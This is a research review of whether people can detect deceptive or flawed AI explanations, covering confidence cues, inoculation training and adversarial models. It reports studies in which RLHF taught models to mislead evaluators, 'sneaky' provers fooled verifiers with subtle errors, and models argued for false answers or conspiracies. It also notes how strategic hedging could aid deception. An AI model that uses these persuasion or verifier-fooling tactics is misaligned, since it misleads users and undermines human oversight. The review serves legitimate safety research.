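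People also disagree about what an AI's confidence means. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence labels. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a confident system had already checked its answer and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". If a false explanation sounded confident, that user would skip checking it, which is the main protection against being misled.

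#### How training discourages hedges

Zhou and colleagues trace the shortage of hedges to training on human preferences. Before this training, the GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 models they tested hedged more often than they expressed certainty; afterwards, they did the reverse. They also examined a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings and scores answers during training. It gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

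The preference is much weaker in the ratings themselves, where hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. People may have rejected some hedged texts because they were vague or contained errors, so these figures don't prove that people disliked the hedges.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest another possible cause. Once a model has committed to an answer, it may generate whatever text best fits it, and confident reasons fit better than doubtful ones. If so, deceptive explanations are especially likely to sound confident when a prompt fixes the wrong answer in advance, as the prompts in *An Assessment of Model-On-Model Deception* did.

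Newer models may hedge differently, but research from 2025 suggests the problem persists. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites one study in which models tended to answer decisively rather than express uncertainty, and another in which the words they used to hedge were considerably inconsistent.

### A cue to error but not to deception

An honest system that hedges when it is unsure gives readers a useful warning. Zhou and colleagues tested this with 50 rounds of capital-city questions, in which the system sounded confident only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong. Participants learned after each round whether they had chosen well. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of the confident answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

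That near-perfect performance would also make participants easy to deceive, because someone who learns to accept 99% of confident answers would probably accept a confident lie from the same source. The experiment included no such lies, but in another version with five confident errors in the first 20 rounds, participants accepted confident wrong answers 73% of the time on average.

The tone of an answer is easy to change. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prompted a language model to write 50 responses to one question, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply. The prompt supplied the right answer, so the doubt in the hedged versions did not reflect the model's own uncertainty. The same method would work for a false answer, and someone who wanted to mislead readers could use the most confident version.

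Deceivers who never hedge make a confident tone a less reliable cue. Suppose half of all explanations are false, and an honest system hedges on 60% of its false explanations and 10% of its correct ones. Then 31% of the unhedged explanations are false. If deceivers who never hedge write half of the false explanations, that share rises to 44%. A reader who still treats a confident tone as a sign of honesty will trust the unhedged explanations too much.

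A deceptive author might also hedge on purpose, since admitting doubt about a minor detail could make the author seem careful and the main claim more believable. Kim and colleagues warn that bad actors could use hedges to make a model's output more persuasive. They cite marketing research by Oba and Berger, who found that hedges persuade best when they suggest something is likely ("probably" rather than "possibly") and are in the first person. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study took hedges as a sign that the AI could not find a clear answer, but one thought the system hedged "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful".

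None of the experiments described here tests hedges in explanations written to deceive. Kim, Liao and colleagues added hedges to Copilot's unintentional mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues used short answers with no argument. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, instructed language models to argue for false answers, but they varied the models' track record and the feedback people received, not how sure the models sounded. A direct test could show people the same deceptive explanation with no hedge, with a hedge on the verdict, and with a hedge on a minor detail. It would also need true explanations in the same three versions.

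### What a confident error costs

Sounding sure is risky for deceivers, because people may lose more trust in a confident source when they catch it in a mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found this with witnesses to a car accident. According to *The Psychologist*, people first found a confident witness more credible than an unsure one. After learning that both had been wrong about what the witnesses had been doing earlier that day, they judged the unsure witness more credible.

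In another pair of experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on calibration, or how well a witness's confidence matched their accuracy. They argue that people trust confidence by default because they assume it is a sign of accuracy, but stop relying on it when they get evidence about the particular witness. If readers treated AI systems the same way, a system that confidently defended falsehoods would lose its influence as they discovered its errors.

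The evidence from AI systems is less encouraging. In the version of the Marvin game with five confident errors, people relied on 81% of confident answers during the first 20 rounds, though only 66% of those answers were right. People who saw no such errors relied on 94% in the early rounds, so the errors did make participants somewhat warier. But their distrust did not reliably track which answers were wrong. In the last 30 rounds, every confident answer was right and every hedged answer was wrong, yet participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. They had even started to rely on hedged answers slightly more often.

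In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues showed chatbot answers with various signs of confidence or links to sources, and measured what people thought before and after learning whether the answer was right. These cues had small effects beforehand and none afterwards. A confident tone then stopped helping, but its effect did not generally reverse as it had for the witnesses.

All of these results depend on people finding out that the source was wrong before they next rely on it, and remembering how sure it had sounded. In the witness experiments and the Marvin game, people found out immediately. Someone who reads an explanation because they can't check the claim usually never finds out, or finds out much later from another source.

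In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the model 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

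The witness results also suggest that a deceptive author could avoid the penalty for confident errors by hedging the falsehoods they expect readers to catch. The unsure witness made the same kind of mistake as the confident one but was seen as more credible afterward.

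## Can training or assistance make readers better at spotting flawed explanations?

Many readers in these experiments accepted explanations whose flaws were visible in the text. Danry and colleagues, who concluded that invalid reasoning makes an explanation less credible, recommend teaching people what to look for and giving them an AI tool to help them while they read.

Software that highlights a contradiction helps readers catch it, but they may miss the next one without the software. To measure whether readers have gained a skill they can use on their own, researchers have to remove the help and test them on new explanations, both true and false, preferably some days later. The largest improvements in this research come from people who still had the help.

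### Questions instead of answers

AI systems that check arguments usually give a verdict and a reason. *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023) tested a system that turns the reason into a question, so that readers have to work out the verdict themselves. For the invalid argument that a spider must be an insect because it has an outer skeleton, an ordinary system might give the explanation that the conclusion doesn't follow, since other animals have outer skeletons too. A questioning system might instead use the question, "If all insects have an outer skeleton, is every animal with an outer skeleton an insect?"

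About 200 people judged whether statements were logically valid. They were better at recognising flawed statements when an AI system asked them questions than when it gave a recommendation with an explanation or gave no feedback. They also became keener to check the information against other sources.

MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, describes the improvement only for logically invalid statements, so it is unclear from this description how people treated valid ones. Readers who take every question as a hint that something is wrong will reject more invalid statements, but also more valid ones. Wanting more information before deciding could reflect either careful reading or general doubt.

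Asking whether every animal with an outer skeleton is an insect also directs the reader to the one step that fails, and finding that step is often the hard part. Readers who got better answers this way may not have learned to find such steps themselves. They also depend on the system to ask about the right step, and a deceptive system could ask about a sound one instead.

Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* presents the method to software designers as a way to reduce overreliance. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's users.

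Other tools make people think before they see the AI's answer. Danry and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier experiment on choosing healthy food in which people had only limited access to the AI's recommendations. They relied less on wrong recommendations but found the task more demanding. The extra effort matters outside a laboratory, where people can switch to a chatbot that just gives them the answer.

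### Hints from a chatbot

In *Hybrid Intelligence for Logical Fallacy Detection*, Kutepova and Al-Khatib (2025) gave each participant ten short statements and asked them to decide whether each one contained a fallacy and explain why. Participants who typed "Hint" got a subtle suggestion from a GPT-3.5 chatbot before answering; the chatbot gave hints only on request. It was instructed never to reveal whether an answer was right.

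Sixty students and recent graduates in the Netherlands did the task alone, and another 20 people did it with the chatbot. The paper's main result is that F1 was higher with the chatbot (0.90) than without it (0.76). F1 combines precision (how many of the statements that people called fallacious really were) with recall (how many of the fallacies they caught). It gives no direct credit for recognising a sound statement. The paper reports precision and recall for each set of statements, which is enough to reconstruct the underlying counts.

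| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Fallacies caught | 303 of 420 (72%) | 131 of 140 (94%) |
| Sound statements called fallacious | 82 of 180 (46%) | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| d′ | 0.70 | 1.86 |

Seven of every ten statements contained a fallacy, so someone who answered "fallacy" every time would have an F1 of 0.82, higher than that of the people who worked alone. A course that only taught people to suspect every statement would therefore have looked successful by this measure.

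The chatbot group caught far more fallacies without rejecting more sound statements, so they had not just become more suspicious. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two apart, was much higher, though these values pool people who may have had different thresholds for rejecting a statement. The fall from 46% to 37% in sound statements wrongly rejected could be due to chance. Both groups found sound statements hard, and the chatbot group asked for more hints about them than about any type of fallacy.

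It is less clear whether the hints caused the improvement. Kutepova and Al-Khatib ran two separate studies and did not randomly assign people to them. They also restricted the chatbot study to people with a strong record on earlier tasks, who may have been better from the start. Hints were also fairly rare. People used them in about 45 of the 200 judgments (22.5%), and 16 of those hints were for sound statements. The chatbot group caught 131 fallacies, compared with the roughly 101 it would have caught at the success rate of people who worked alone. Even if each of the remaining 29 or so hints had turned a miss into a catch, they would only just account for the gain.

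Kutepova and Al-Khatib suggest a placebo effect, in which people did better because they believed they had AI support. The chatbot also asked people to elaborate when their reasons were too short. Among those who worked alone, longer reasons correlated with better answers (0.325), so having to write more may have helped. But people who understood an argument may also have had more to write.

The materials may also have made the task easier. The fallacious statements came mostly from quizzes and educational websites, and the sound ones from a separate collection of evidence for debates. The full text of one "sound" statement is just a claim, with no argument, that online shopping gives people in remote areas access to goods normally sold only in large cities. People could learn to tell the two collections apart by style, which would not help them judge AI explanations that all come from the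 same model.

The paper concludes that people with the chatbot outperformed language models working alone, citing an F1 of up to 0.96. But that figure averages scores across types of fallacy and excludes the sound statements, so people lost no points for rejecting a sound statement. With those statements included, people with the chatbot scored 0.90, and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 0.92 alone. The paper may have averaged the two scores differently, so the difference means little. Still, someone who copied GPT-4o's answers might have scored about as well as someone who reasoned with hints, and would have learned less.

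### What remains without the AI

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested people with and without an AI's help over four weeks. Participants judged news items, each a headline with an image, and about half the items were AI-generated fakes. News items aren't explanations, so the experiment bears on this question only indirectly, but it separates the effect of AI help from people's own skill more clearly than the others do.

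Of 105 people recruited in the United States and Britain, 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks. In each of three sessions, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, they judged four items alone, two real and two fake. They then discussed the same items with an AI system, for up to nine exchanges each, and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items alone.

The system used GPT-4o with a Google search tool. The researchers instructed it to acknowledge the person's reasoning, present evidence and persuade them of the correct answer. They had first removed the 6 of 55 items that the system got wrong, so participants could do well by trusting it. Participants changed their initial answer in 81% of conversations when it was wrong and kept it in 99% when it was right.

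The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Session | Gain during the AI dialogue | Accuracy before the dialogue, compared with week 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | +22.4 | |
| Week 2 | +15.3 | +3.4 |
| Week 4 | +26.1 | −6.8 |

Accuracy before the dialogue is the better measure of lasting skill, because participants had gone two weeks without the system. Neither change in this measure was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for week 4 runs from −15.3 to +1.7 points, so a worthwhile improvement is unlikely, but the data are compatible with no change or a considerable loss.

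Participants did worse on the new items, which they judged straight after the dialogues. By week 4, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in week 0 (p < 0.001). Nearly all of the decline was on fakes, where accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks. Accuracy on real items hardly changed, so participants became worse at telling real news from fake.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may damage people's ability to detect misinformation in the long run. Their data support this only weakly, because the significant decline appears just after people used the system, and they seem to have largely recovered by the next session. The researchers mention tiredness as a possible cause, and by the final test people had been through about 36 exchanges with a chatbot. No group did the same tests without AI, so we can't tell how much performance falls from boredom alone. Later sessions may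 also have had harder fakes, since the researchers divided only 49 items among the study's phases.

#### Feeling taught

Eighteen of the 67 participants were sceptical of the system at first but came to believe they had learned something from it. One reported learning nothing from it in week 0, but in week 4 described learning to compare several credible sources. Rani and colleagues contrast such reports with the fall in accuracy. But they measured that fall across all participants, and these 18 may have done better than the rest.

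The categories are loose. The researchers use one remark, from a person who described themselves as "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the facts, to illustrate both growing scepticism and growing dependence. A keyword count of the conversations gives some support for dependence. Expressions of agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% in week 0 to 28.5% in week 4, while signs of independent thinking stayed at around 7%.

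#### Would a different dialogue teach more?

The system was meant to persuade people about particular items, so it is not very surprising that they didn't learn a general method. Some conversations included more teaching than others, and the researchers had a language model label the strategies in each. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy on fakes during the dialogue (−0.18) and higher accuracy on fakes afterwards (+0.29, p = 0.047). Giving away the answer at the start correlated with lower accuracy in the tests before the dialogue (−0.31).

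This pattern fits the 2023 experiment on AI-framed questions, and it would explain why the tools that help people most during use may teach them the least. But the pattern is only suggestive, because the researchers tested many strategies and a p-value of 0.047 could easily turn up by chance among that many tests. The system may also have asked more questions of people who were already reasoning well.

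More practice might also help. Participants discussed only 12 items in four weeks, while people playing Zhou and colleagues' capital-city game took about 20 rounds to learn even the perfectly reliable hedges.

People can retain some skill from AI help. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) studied explanations that compare the AI's choice with the one the person was likely to make. These explanations directly address the reader's likely mistake, which an ordinary explanation of why an answer is right may never do. For example, a contrastive explanation might say why flight recorders are orange despite the name "black box". The researchers measured learning separately from accuracy with the AI present, and their positive result is a reason not to generalize Rani and colleagues' finding to all AI assistance.

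Si and colleagues didn't tailor their contrastive explanations to the reader's likely error, and they didn't test for a lasting skill.

### Teaching misleading techniques in advance

Psychologists have done most of the research on training under the name of inoculation, by analogy with vaccines. Inoculation exposes people to a weak form of a misleading argument so that they resist stronger forms later. *Citizens Versus the Internet* contrasts this with debunking, which refutes a particular claim after people have encountered it. Inoculation is meant to build a skill that works on any topic.

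In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues describe five short videos they made for this purpose. Each one warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains what is wrong with a misleading technique, and shows a "microdose" of it in a harmless, funny example. The examples are fictional and avoid politics so that viewers don't become defensive. One comes from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

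The videos cover emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and attacks on a person's character. The researchers tested the videos in six randomised studies with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632. They concluded that the videos improved people's resistance to misinformation.

Only two of the five techniques, incoherence and false dilemmas, are closely related to the cues in AI explanations. Incoherence is internal inconsistency, and a false dilemma is a kind of invalid reasoning. The other three are outrage, scapegoating and insults, and an explanation can defend a false answer without using any of them. Even the lesson on incoherence may not carry over easily, because a comedy sketch can make a contradiction obvious, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to compare two population figures to find one.

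Inoculation might warn readers that figures in an AI answer can undermine its conclusion, and show them how to compare the two. Readers could practice on a mild example of the error, such as an answer that calls a café "open every day, except weekdays and weekends". This might not teach them to check answers that require a calculation, such as dividing one population by another.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) used a similar approach for arguments about climate change. News coverage that gave contrarians equal voice with climate scientists lowered people's estimates of how far scientists agree. Misinformation about that agreement divided people further, with strong supporters of free markets becoming less accepting of human-caused climate change. Explaining the misleading technique beforehand reduced its influence. The study measured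 beliefs about the climate and the scientific consensus, so it shows that people can resist being moved by a bad argument, but not that they can pick one out from a set of good and bad ones.

Rani and colleagues cite two studies in which teaching people about informal fallacies made them better at detecting fake news. They also note that inoculation requires teachers to anticipate which techniques people will encounter, and that its benefit often doesn't extend to other kinds of misinformation.

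#### How large the effects are

*Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* combines 42 studies. Training lowered the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations, so the average trained person found it less credible than about 64% of untrained people did. Training also raised the perceived credibility of real information by 0.20 standard deviations. It had a smaller effect on willingness to share real information (0.09) and did not significantly affect willingness to share misinformation.

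These averages come from studies in which people generally knew they were supposed to judge something. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) point out that inoculation clearly helps people name a technique when a researcher asks about it, but that people may not notice it unprompted. They tested lessons on emotional language and emotional manipulation in a social media feed and found limited benefits (*Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*).

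Chatbot users ask a question because they want the answer, and nobody asks them to check whether each sentence of the explanation follows from the one before. In Kim and colleagues' main experiment, most of the contradictory explanations succeeded despite a general warning at the start. A trained reader would have to remember to use the training as well as how to use it.

### Does training make people doubt everything?

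In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed experiments on games that teach manipulation techniques. They concluded that the games made players more likely to call news false but no better at telling true from false. In 2024, Hoes and colleagues presented evidence that common measures against misinformation also lower belief in true information. If training just makes readers more sceptical of all explanations, they would reject many honest ones.

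The meta-analysis is the strongest evidence that training does more than make people suspicious. Suspicion alone would have led people to rate real information as less credible, but on average they rated it as more credible. But an average over 42 studies can hide differences between kinds of training, and games may still have the effect that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham describe.

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* also checked whether people had just started calling everything false, by splitting its results into four kinds of statement. One lesson, about accuracy, made people slightly better at recognising false statements that argued for delaying climate action, by 0.11 standard deviations, but no better at recognising false statements in favour of climate action. People who had started calling everything false would have improved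 on both.

The results for true statements are less reassuring. The confidence intervals for the two kinds of true statement were −0.16 to 0.07 and −0.19 to 0.01, mostly in the direction of worse performance. Both the gain and any loss were small, and the researchers describe these analyses as exploratory.

Applying these findings to AI explanations raises a further problem. Teaching people to spot a technique helps them tell true items from false ones when only the false items use it, because the technique is then a good cue. But honest AI explanations also contain gaps and missing steps. In Danry and colleagues' set of headlines, honest explanations were invalid just as often as deceptive ones, so logic training would not have improved discrimination there.

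The chatbot study's results for sound statements support the same conclusion. When asked to look for fallacies, participants who worked alone called 46% of these statements fallacious. Kutepova and Al-Khatib think that personal beliefs about controversial topics such as vaccination may partly explain this, and note that experts also often disagree about whether an argument contains a fallacy. A logic course would have to spend as much time on recognising adequate reasoning as on finding errors. It would also have to teach people not to reject a claim just because the argument for it is bad.

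### How long training lasts

Inoculation, the approach Cook and colleagues used, can have lasting effects. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* cites research in which it still gave full protection against climate misinformation after a week. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* also describes its effects as relatively stable over time, but gives a more cautious assessment of simple forewarnings and labels. This distinction makes sense, because a warning that an answer may be wrong, such as the small print under a chatbot's text box, gives readers nothing to practise.

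A week is short compared with the years over which people use chatbots, and the lasting resistance in that research was to misinformation on a topic people had been prepared for. Remembering that one argument about the climate is misleading is easier than applying a rule about contradictions to an unfamiliar medical answer.

Booster sessions could counter the fading of training effects, but what readers practice in them matters. Rani and colleagues' participants had three sessions in four weeks and did not improve, perhaps because an AI found the answer for them each time. A booster that asked readers to find the flaw before seeing the correct answer would at least give them practice at spotting flaws.

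None of the inoculation research described here trained people on explanations written by an AI, and a course based on cartoons or old quiz questions might prepare them for flaws that current models rarely make. *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (Chen, Greschner and colleagues, 2025) also found that people were worse at detecting fallacies when an AI had framed the argument emotionally. If readers practice only on neutral text, their results could therefore overstate how well they will do against an author who chooses wording to persuade them.

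## Do the cues survive when the author is a stronger or adversarial model?

Many of the flawed explanations in these experiments came from older models that nobody had trained to deceive. Some of the GPT-3 explanations, for example, were unrelated to the headlines in Danry and colleagues' study. Flawed explanations from newer models could be harder to catch because the models are more capable, because developers trained them on human approval, or because someone told or trained them to persuade. These factors can occur together in one system, but they affect the cues differently.

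### What each change should do to the cues

A more capable model should contradict itself less and leave fewer gaps in its reasoning, because many of these flaws are accidental. When Si and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to defend a falsehood, it sometimes argued against it by mistake. But accidental flaws also become rarer in true explanations. Suppose contradictions fall from 40 to 4 in every 100 false explanations, and from 10 to 1 in every 100 true ones. If half of all explanations are false, four in five of those with a contradiction are false both before and after the drop. However, a reader who relies on contradictions to spot false explanations would miss 96 in every 100, up from 60.

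Readers' prior knowledge may also help less against a stronger model. A capable model answers easy questions correctly unless someone instructs it to answer wrongly, so its remaining mistakes are mostly on subjects where few readers know enough to notice them.

Training on human approval is more selective. Flaws that the people rating a model's answers notice and mark down should become rarer, but flaws they miss aren't penalized. This should remove obvious contradictions, irrelevant reasons and statements that most raters know to be false. It probably also removes hedges, given that the reward model Zhou and colleagues examined gave them low scores.

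Vague wording, by contrast, may become more common. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compares a model before and after training on human feedback. After training, a much larger share of its responses got a perfect rating (more than 80%). On a set of shopping questions, its responses also contained more weasel words (vague phrases such as "many experts believe"), unverified claims, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true).

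Telling a model to persuade can lead it to leave out doubts and pick the arguments most likely to work. The model can't remove flaws it can't detect, so the instruction matters most when the model is already capable. Training a model to persuade has a broader effect, because it rewards any tactic that wins people over, including ones nobody thought to request.

A capable deceiver can argue validly from a false premise, such as an invented population figure that only a reader who knows the real figure could reject.

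An explanation can deceive by leaving out a fact, even if all its premises are true. "Five large trials found that the drug lowers blood pressure" may be true, but it misleads if nine other trials found no effect. Checking the logic doesn't help a reader tell a misleading argument like this from an honest one, because honest arguments from evidence are not strictly valid either.

### What training on approval did to wrong answers

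In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether approval training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes models misleading when nobody intends it to.

In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it separately with each of two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of such arguments, and the other was based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. In a second task, a model wrote short programs and earned a reward if the programs passed the two easiest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

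For the passages, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, with the text in front of them. For the programs, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes each and could run the code. The table shows how their judgments changed with training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
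| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs themselves were hardly more often correct than before.

The last column covers only the questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The passage questions had only two options, so the model must have defended the same wrong answer both times. Differences between questions could explain the results of Danry and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues, but not this result, so the arguments themselves must have become more convincing.

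Training the model made evaluators worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more generous. When people accept a wrong output, the approval rate and the error rate rise by the same amount, so the gap between the two rates depends only on how people treat correct outputs. With the task-specific reward, approval rose by 6.0 points and errors by 15.6. If about half of the answers were correct throughout, people accepted correct answers about 10 points less often after training and wrong answers far more often. By the same calculation, acceptance of correct outputs hardly changed in the other two settings.

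The researchers' examples suggest which cues disappeared after training. Before training, one argument switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and the evaluator noticed. After training, the arguments stuck to one answer. Obvious errors about cause and effect gave way to subtler ones. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. These are selected examples with evaluators' comments, so we can't tell from them how much rarer each flaw became.

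Some flaws were still detectable. In one example, the trained model argued that free access to journals would bring publishers more money, and supported this with estimates of how much it would add to the British and American economies. An evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". But a gain for the whole economy doesn't mean a gain for publishers, so a reader could have rejected the argument without knowing whether the figures were real.

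Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on whether the output was correct. Correctness improved, and people's approval of wrong outputs rose much less. On the passages, the arguments were generally unconvincing, and many evaluators chose "unsure". This suggests that the approval reward, rather than further training in general, made the arguments misleading.

### Whether ordinary training would do the same

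Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attribute much of the result to mistakes in the training setup. They found that training gave the model only the first few hundred tokens of each passage and gave the reward models none of it. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that 86–88% of the truncated examples lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. When the model can't find the answer and the reward model can't check it, the model can increase its reward only by sounding right.

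They then reran the version with the general reward. They switched to a newer model, prompted it to reason before answering, and gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They say the missing text fully explains the original effect, but another of their runs doesn't quite support this. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original setup it had fallen. So the newer model or the new prompt must also have made a difference.

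*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts. They also say they withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The dispute is mainly about whether developers' usual methods produce misleading models. Chandna and colleagues' retrained model was still wrong 28% of the time, and because they did not repeat the human study, it is unknown whether its wrong answers became more convincing. The original human results still show what happens when training rewards arguments that a judge can't check. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject can't easily check its arguments either, and their ratings may be used to train the next model.

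### Training for solutions that a weaker judge can check

Developers could instead reward a model for explanations whose errors are easy to find. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics. A large model, the prover, wrote worked solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scored how likely each was to be correct.

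They define "checkable" by two conditions. Completeness means that the prover's solutions are always correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover of the same type trained to fool it. They prove that a game with suitable rewards, in which the verifier chooses its strategy first, can settle into a stable state exactly when both conditions hold. The proof assumes provers that can produce any solution, so it doesn't guarantee anything about real models.

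In practice, training went in rounds:

1. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover then practised two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that did.
3. A fresh verifier trained on solutions that included those from earlier rounds, and the process started again.

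The prover's reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution exceeded the average for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. If a solution beat the average by 0.5, the prover gained 0.5 when the solution fitted its role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and lost 0.5 when it didn't. Below-average solutions earned a reward of −1, whether correct or not.

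This differs from training on approval, which rewards any convincing solution, and from training on correctness, which rewards any solution with the right final answer. The model that the researchers trained only for correctness solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem several ways, and became largely unintelligible. Greater skill at a task can therefore produce text in which readers can't find any cue, instead of the polished, consistent text they might expect.

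In the main human study, 75 contractors made nearly 16,000 judgments, with 45 seconds for each solution. They became slower and less accurate as the correctness-only training went on, but faster and more accurate over successive rounds with the helpful prover. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained model's, and more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a shortfall the researchers call a "legibility tax".

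#### How the sneaky solutions changed

Early wrong solutions were easy to dismiss. One added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours into 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. Another discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" instead of counting the glasses.

A later one calculated how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. It added up the rooms correctly, rounded up to whole gallons and split the bill evenly. But it gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it had them buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. The steps after the division follow logically from the wrong figure. A reader who checks the division can catch the error by noticing that three gallons would cover 1,200 square feet, but the reader has to check that step.

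GPT-4's ratings of short sections of the wrong solutions show the same change. The average section became more valid over the rounds, while the worst section stayed very poor. The flaw was still in the text, but readers had to find it among many good steps.

Contractors also became less accurate at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds, although they still labelled a fairly high share correctly. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as possibly flawed, and it had only 10 contractors. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness could have caused the decline, though practice would have hidden some of it.

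The verifiers became harder to fool. New sneaky provers generally needed more training to find wrong solutions that convinced verifiers from later rounds. This didn't work when the verifier was as large as the prover, possibly because the prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes too easily.

A later paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), splits the work between two models. One solves the problem and is rewarded only for correctness. The other translates the solution into a form that a weaker judge can check. The translator is meant to represent the solution faithfully, so if the solution is wrong, the translation should make the error easier to find. The paper reports stable training without the legibility tax.

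All of these methods need both problems with known answers and a developer who wants readers to catch mistakes. Someone who wants to mislead readers could train a model only for the sneaky role.

### Models that argue for false claims in conversation

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested people against models instructed to persuade them. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question. Some worked alone, and others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader had to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money for successful persuasion. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a person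 or an AI and might not be helpful.

The table shows the share of questions they answered correctly and the d′ calculated from those shares. The d′ of those who worked alone is what someone with the same knowledge would score by ignoring the persuader.

| Quiz takers | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 |
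| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.09 |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 1.06 |

Claude was more persuasive than people both when it argued for true claims and when it argued for false ones, and the two effects cancelled out. Quiz takers who read its arguments were no better at telling true from false than if they had ignored them. If the false arguments contained useful cues, the quiz takers got no overall benefit from them.

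The paper also reports how often quiz takers followed the persuader's advice, and these figures look better for them. They followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.3. With two options, following correct advice should be the same as answering correctly, so it is unclear why one table has 88.6% and the other 82.4%. Even on these figures, Claude's false arguments succeeded more often than human persuaders' did (35.4%).

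Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders wrote 14. Claude also hedged less, but how much a persuader hedged did not predict whether quiz takers followed the advice. The use of extreme words such as "completely" and "totally" did predict it, and statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of Claude's 8-point advantage. These words may only be a sign of some other feature that persuaded quiz takers. The analysis compares Claude with human persuaders, so it doesn't show whether extreme words are more common in false arguments than in true ones.

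#### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue for or against it. The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The second used the standard version, which promoted conspiracies just as readily. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to use only accurate arguments.

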